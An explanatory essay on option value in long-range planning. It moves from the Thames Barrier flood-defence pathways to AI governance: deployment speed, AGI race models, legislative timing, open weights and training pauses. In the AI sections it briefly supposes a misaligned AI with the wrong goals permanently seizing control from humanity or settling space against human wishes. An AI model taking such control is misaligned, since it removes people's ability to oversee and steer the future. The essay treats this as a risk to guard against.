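The plan contains several alternative sequences of measures, which planners call pathways. The planners discarded options that would not work, cost too much, harmed the environment or obstructed shipping, which left four (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). London could improve the existing barrier, improve it and also let selected marshes flood during storm tides, build a new barrier downstream, or have a barrier with locks that boats can use while the gates are shut. Maintenance and the first raising of the walls come first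 in the plan, so the agency can begin them before it chooses a pathway.

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* illustrates how planners can calculate the latest safe date for a decision. They project an indicator such as sea level to estimate when a defence will no longer be adequate, then subtract the time that planning and construction will take. Because the projection is uncertain, they should allow for the early end of the range. If a barrier will probably be adequate until 2070 but might fall below the required standard in 2060, and a replacement takes 30 years, they should decide by 2030 instead of 2040.

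The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, covers ten indicators. Five concern the water and the defences: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls and the operation of the barrier. The others are the people and property at risk, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the river, and attitudes to flooding. When an indicator changes, the agency normally keeps the planned wall heights but moves the dates. It can also switch to another pathway if the projections change greatly.

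One important limit is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, above which engineers would have too little time for maintenance. Raising the upstream walls reduces closures because the agency can then let higher tides through. The yearly count alone is a poor warning, though. It reached 50 in 2013–14 but exceeded 10 in only two other years up to 2020, and the agency found no statistically significant increase. The agency therefore uses projected spring tide heights to predict when closures will reach the limit. The limit of 50 is a judgement, and *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* uses 70 in one timetable.

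### What the reviews changed

At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames Estuary, the sea rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. For its review, the Environment Agency adopted the highest of the new UK projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* give the revised deadlines.

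| Step | 2012 plan | Present plan |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choice of option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Chosen option working, downstream walls raised again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency now plans to choose an option ten years earlier because it allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. London still needs the result by 2070. An error in the estimated building time can therefore matter as much as an error in the estimated sea level rise.

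In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. Its later economic review found that the costs and benefits of the options were much closer together, so it kept them all open. There are now seven, partly because a new barrier could go in either of two places. The agency expects to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whichever option it chooses. Four of the seven are about equally good value, so if the agency had kept only its two favourites in 2012, it would have lost some options that now look about as good.

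To keep its options open, the agency needs rights to the land for every one of them until it chooses, in an estuary where many others want to build. To gain time, it also intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods in west London by 2035. This will reduce wear on the gates, but the people who live there will need other protection.

In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials thought London might need to replace the Thames Barrier between 2050 and 2060. They expected the replacement to cost at least £20 billion and take as long as 30 years to build. If it takes 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, so it may already be late. The cost exceeds the £16.2 billion that the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* gives for all the work up to 2100. At a discount rate of 3.5%, putting off £20 billion of spending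 by a year saves about £0.7 billion, which is a reason not to build too early. But that saving must be weighed against the risk to some 1.4 million people.

### Pathways without probabilities

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this kind of planning into a general method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners first state their objectives and test the present system against a range of possible futures to see where it would fall short. They then list measures that could fill the gaps and work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting the objectives. The date at which a measure reaches that limit depends on which future occurs. For example, a wall that can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise lasts 50 years if the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, and 100 years at half that rate.

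The planners then draw a map, similar to a metro map, showing which measures can follow which. They choose one or more preferred routes, add measures that keep the alternatives available, and decide what to monitor and which triggers will start the next step. They then carry out the first measures, watch for the triggers, and revise the map as they learn.

Formal real options valuation asks for more. Suppose an ordinary sea wall costs 50, but if the sea rises fast the city will have to replace it in 30 years for 90. A wall with wider foundations costs 60, and the city can raise it for 40. A wall built high from the start costs 90. At a discount rate of 3.5%, spending in 30 years counts for 36% of its face value. If p is the probability of a fast rise, the expected costs are

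- ordinary wall: 50 + 32p
- wall with wider foundations: 60 + 14p
- high wall: 90.

With even odds, the wall with wider foundations costs 67, which is 23 less than the high wall but 1 more than the ordinary wall, which costs 66. As with the parking garage, the flexible design is clearly better than the large fixed one. But the wider foundations are worth paying for over the ordinary wall if p is above 56%, so a planner who thinks p could be anywhere from 30 to 80% gets no definite answer. Initial results also favoured flexibility when engineers applied real options to a stretch of the Thames estuary, using a flood-risk model and a search algorithm to find the best adaptive strategies.

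Planners can map pathways without estimating p, but they need some view of what is likely to choose between them. Planning for the highest projection, as the agency does for its deadlines, is close to setting p at 1, and in this example it would favour the wider foundations. That is defensible when a flood would be disastrous, and the agency also tests its plan against other projections. Formal valuation is probably most useful for providing a break-even figure such as 56%, because planners who can't agree on a value for p may still agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

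### Do authorities act on triggers?

Firms often fail to stop disappointing projects, but the danger for flood authorities is failing to start in time. There is little direct evidence on whether they act when a trigger is reached. *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, a British evidence review, calls the Thames plan a world-leading example of an adaptive plan in action, but most of the plan's deadlines for large construction are still ahead.

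The agency has at least changed its dates in response to its monitoring, although the revised plan it promised for 2022 appeared in April 2023. The 50 closures of 2013–14 were a small test of the limit on closures. The agency told Carbon Brief, a climate news website, that its figures refer to an average over time. Using an average is sensible because one stormy winter isn't a trend, but unless the agency also fixes the number of years in the average, people can keep disputing whether closures have reached the limit.

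Money and ownership are harder problems. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* calls for an investment strategy by 2025. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the agency was still exploring how to fund the work in August 2026, and that people inside the agency doubt it can get enough landowners to raise the upstream walls. Other organisations and landowners maintain 88% of the estuary's fixed defences. If they raise the upstream walls late, the agency will have to close the barrier more often, leaving less time to maintain it.

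## Keeping choices open about advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people are deeply uncertain about what is ultimately worth aiming for, so they should preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. This means preventing existential catastrophes, which include extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI system that permanently took control away from people could be such a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

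### Could survivors choose to stop?

Some writers apply the argument to extinction alone. They say that even someone who fears the future will be bad should want humanity to survive for now, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors could still decide later to end or limit humanity's future. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested in 2014 that humanity could always let itself die out or greatly reduce its numbers. Others have in mind a milder choice, not settling space, which would avoid spreading suffering on a vast scale.

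The value of the option to stop is the probability of a bad future, multiplied by how bad it would be and by the chance that people in that future could and would stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that this last chance is smallest in the worst futures. People would need good values, a sound idea of what settling space would bring, and enough coordination to prevent any one group from going ahead alone before they could hold back for moral reasons. People like that would probably settle space fairly well anyway. The worst futures are likely to be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI with the wrong goals, that would have no wish to stop.

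Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented figures for the value of settling space. They are unsure who will be in control and which moral view they would hold after careful thought.

| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents would stop the −10 future, which raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. It would be worth 28.75 if someone could also stop the two futures under indifferent agents. Even a one-in-ten chance of stopping the −100 future would add another 2.5 to the average and make it positive. The argument depends heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz valued the option at 0.07, on a scale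 where the future's value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, makes the same objection but concedes that some option value remains. Even after long reflection, there may still be some risk of suffering to reduce. Our descendants will also know more, and might discover that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere is a bigger danger than causing it. And if many people conclude on reflection that happiness is well worth creating, the future is probably better by that standard than it looks now. Gloor thinks these reasons become important for someone who finds that view reasonably likely, but rejects the claim that a credence as low as 1% in it would make preventing extinction a top priority.

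The holder of a share option also decides whether to use it, but other people will make the later choices about advanced AI. A commenter on the forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* doubts that humanity would make the choices the commenter would make, and another points out that one of the options kept open is losing control. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, adds that survival is necessary for a wise future but doesn't guarantee one.

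These objections seem right about extinction, but they don't refute Bostrom's broader claim, because he wanted to preserve humanity's ability to steer the future as well as its survival. They also apply less to AI than to other dangers. Gloor notes that a nuclear war or a pandemic would set technology back, while a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would probably settle space itself. Preventing that outcome protects people's choices as well as their lives. Gloor's main reservation is that an AI with almost the right goals might occasionally cause more suffering than one with random goals.

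### How fast to deploy

Most decisions about AI concern systems that already bring benefits, so waiting means giving up some of those benefits. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. In the model, the best approach is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

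For example, suppose that starting to use AI in an industry this year instead of next brings a gain of 1, but there is a 10% chance that the AI will prove harmful after the industry has come to depend on it. If the lasting harm would be 8, the expected loss from starting now is 0.8, which is less than the gain, so it is better to start. If faster progress doubles the harm to 16, the expected loss rises to 1.6, and it is better to wait and find out whether the AI is harmful. Faster progress also makes the good outcome better, but society gets those later benefits whether it starts now or next year, so of the two outcomes only the bad one affects the choice, as in Bernanke's rule for investors.

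Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule that applies equally to every industry helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports their tentative conclusion that a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions in particular industries, could work best.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning by doing as well as by waiting. In its model, a firm can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gains.

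Suppose a system can run for two years at any scale up to 10. For each unit of scale, society gains 1 a year if the system is safe and loses 5 a year if it is harmful. The probability that it is harmful is 20%. If a year of study would show whether the system is safe without anyone using it, the regulator should allow no use in the first year and full use in the second if the system proves safe. Society would then gain 8 on average. If people can learn only by running the system at a scale of at least 1, the regulator should allow a scale of 1 in the first year. The average gain falls to 6.8 because a trial of a harmful system can't be undone, so its harm continues in the second year. A firm that bore only a fifth of the harm would go to full scale immediately, and society would lose 4 on average.

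Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as information arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, and the firm may go more slowly without penalty. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, regardless of what the firm privately learns or how much of the harm it ignores. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can't improve on its own best path. If the firm has bad news and holds back, society gains too, because the firm is less cautious than the regulator. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule that both gives that guarantee and leaves the regulator no reason to replace it later.

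The guarantee doesn't protect against the regulator's own errors. In the example, a regulator who thought the chance of harm was 5% would allow full scale at once. If the true figure were 20%, society would lose the same 4. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the fear that a rival will go first.

### Racing against a rival

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models that fear. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. AGI is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. The rival who comes second gets a share S of its value. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each side D. The expected payoffs are

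- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which payoff is larger. Leading is better than following when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 1, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The rivals then deploy as soon as V, the value of winning, passes 1.25. If D, the damage to each side from unsafe AGI, is 10, the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above 3.75, and the two sides together expect to gain only if it is above 6.25. When V is 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2, so each side would rather lead. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region because it raises the leader's break-even point, while the rivals still deploy at 1.25.

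This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the other side doesn't. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 1.4. At a value of 2, a side does better to hold back if it believes its rival is more than 30% likely to do the same. If D is 100 instead of 10, that threshold falls to 3%. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal when restraint might be mutual. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their study concerns the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of the United States and China, but it is a claim about how two governments behave, which the algebra can't establish.

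Tan doesn't calculate the value of the option to wait either, leaving that for later work. In the model, more time for safety research makes AGI safer, and V fluctuates, but the thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment. Tan shows that rivalry can override the reasons for waiting, but not how strong those reasons are.

Mistrust makes the race worse. A side that thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% expects to gain an extra 1 from going first when D is 10. It would then deploy whenever V is positive. An accident that made catastrophe look worse would strengthen this motive, so Tan doubts that a "warning shot" would slow the race by itself.

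Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Making the leader alone liable for twice D if its AGI is unsafe would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, which is best for the two sides together. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan would collect the liability in advance as a deposit, but concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help, especially against accidents that people would survive.

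### Should legislators wait?

Legislators also have an option, because they can pass a law now or wait and pass one later. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that they should usually wait to see where problems arise, because writing new rules for every innovation risks getting governance wrong. In the meantime, Rinehart says, governments can use consumer protection law, product recalls, discrimination cases and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Rinehart acknowledges that the legislators' option creates uncertainty for companies, which is one reason large technology firms ask for federal rules.

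The argument for waiting works best for harms that existing law can remedy after they occur, such as discrimination in hiring. For existential risks, Rinehart says detection matters more than prevention. But detection requires people who can test the systems, as well as companies that have to share what they know, and waiting doesn't provide either.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from that gap. They agree that governments should avoid regulating too much in the short term, but argue that governments must prepare if they are to have a useful choice later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

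- AI could bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build.

They differ from Rinehart mainly in the last assumption. A government has to start hiring and training AI experts before it knows what they will regulate, just as London must choose a flood barrier decades before it needs one.

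Winter and Bullock want companies to publish basic safety information and report sensitive details confidentially to the government, with independent auditors checking both their plans and their compliance. They also want protection for whistleblowers, more government testing of AI models, better security against theft, and higher pay for public-sector experts. They think Congress should not override state AI laws until it has decided on a federal approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked most state AI regulation for years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expect it would have been slow to replace or repeal such a ban.

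They would spend almost without limit on these measures because they think a 5% chance of helping with so large a change justifies the cost. So the money could be worth spending, but governments still have to compare the measures with other ways of reducing the same risks.

One objection is that officials who have new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures supply information and staff, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them. This answer is convincing for whistleblower protection and testing, which give officials little to abuse. It is less convincing for the flexible rule-making powers they also recommend, since an agency that can redefine which models a law covers can also extend the law's reach.

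Some people want binding rules now, such as a licensing system that would let companies develop only systems already proven safe. They argue that even a small chance of extinction outweighs very large finite benefits, and that preventing harm is cheaper than repairing it. Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian states, that AI might prevent a war or a pandemic, and that governments predict technology badly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading system.

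The case for rules now is strongest where harm would be irreversible and might come before legislators could respond. An agency without authority couldn't act on even excellent information, and if Congress is too slow to repeal a bad law, it may also be too slow to pass a good one. The best answer seems to be one that Winter and Bullock list themselves, an "if-then" rule that a legislature passes in advance but that takes effect only under a stated condition. For example, a law could require a licence for any model that passes a specified test of its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Such a rule costs companies little if the danger never appears, and legislators don't have to vote again if it does. The difficulty is choosing a condition that won't soon be out of date, as SB 1047's cost threshold would have been.

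### Publishing a model's weights

Companies face a similar choice when they release a model. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A developer can keep the weights private and publish them later, but it can never recall the copies once it has published them. Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Winter and Bullock point out that a company with secure weights can delay release if tests reveal a dangerous ability. The company loses that choice if a foreign government or criminal group steals the weights.

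Publishing the weights, however, gives other people options. A hospital with its own copy can keep using a model after the developer withdraws it or raises the price. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. They may also find faults that the developer missed, which is a form of learning by doing.

The value of withholding a model's weights depends on what others have already published. If similar weights are freely available, keeping one more set private protects little. If a model has a new and dangerous ability, the developer has good reason to offer access through its own service first and publish the weights only after outsiders have tested the model. Users then have to rely on the developer's service for some months, but the developer can still correct a mistake.

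US policy has leaned towards openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models. The EU's AI Act exempts them from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Monitoring preserves the government's choice about future models, but not about any that developers publish in the meantime.

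### What six weeks can teach

An AI company can also pause before it trains a model. Suppose it delayed training by six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models act as people intend). If its smaller-scale research continued during the pause, dangerous abilities would probably be delayed by less than six weeks.

Waiting a year was valuable in the factory example because the widget price became known during that year. A company that stops training for six weeks learns much less about its next model, because people learn how a model behaves mostly by training and testing it. Engineers can still use the time to study existing models and strengthen security. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat such work as a separate reason to slow down, since it can reduce the danger even if nobody learns anything new about that danger. Six weeks is rarely long enough for a legislature to pass a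 law.

What the company learned during the six weeks would have option value only if it could change what the company did afterward. A set end date doesn't give the company a trigger for acting. Pausing the release of new models until the filters against misuse improved would come closer, provided the company decided in advance how good the filters had to be.

A delay can also show how rivals respond. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in the example above, a 30% chance that the other side would also hold back was enough to make restraint worthwhile. A company can learn something about that chance by pausing first. A short pause sacrifices fairly little, although rivals who match it might not match a long one. The companies would also need a way to check on each other. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would ease the race while both sides were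 far from deployment, but could set off a rush to deploy if one side learned that the other was close.
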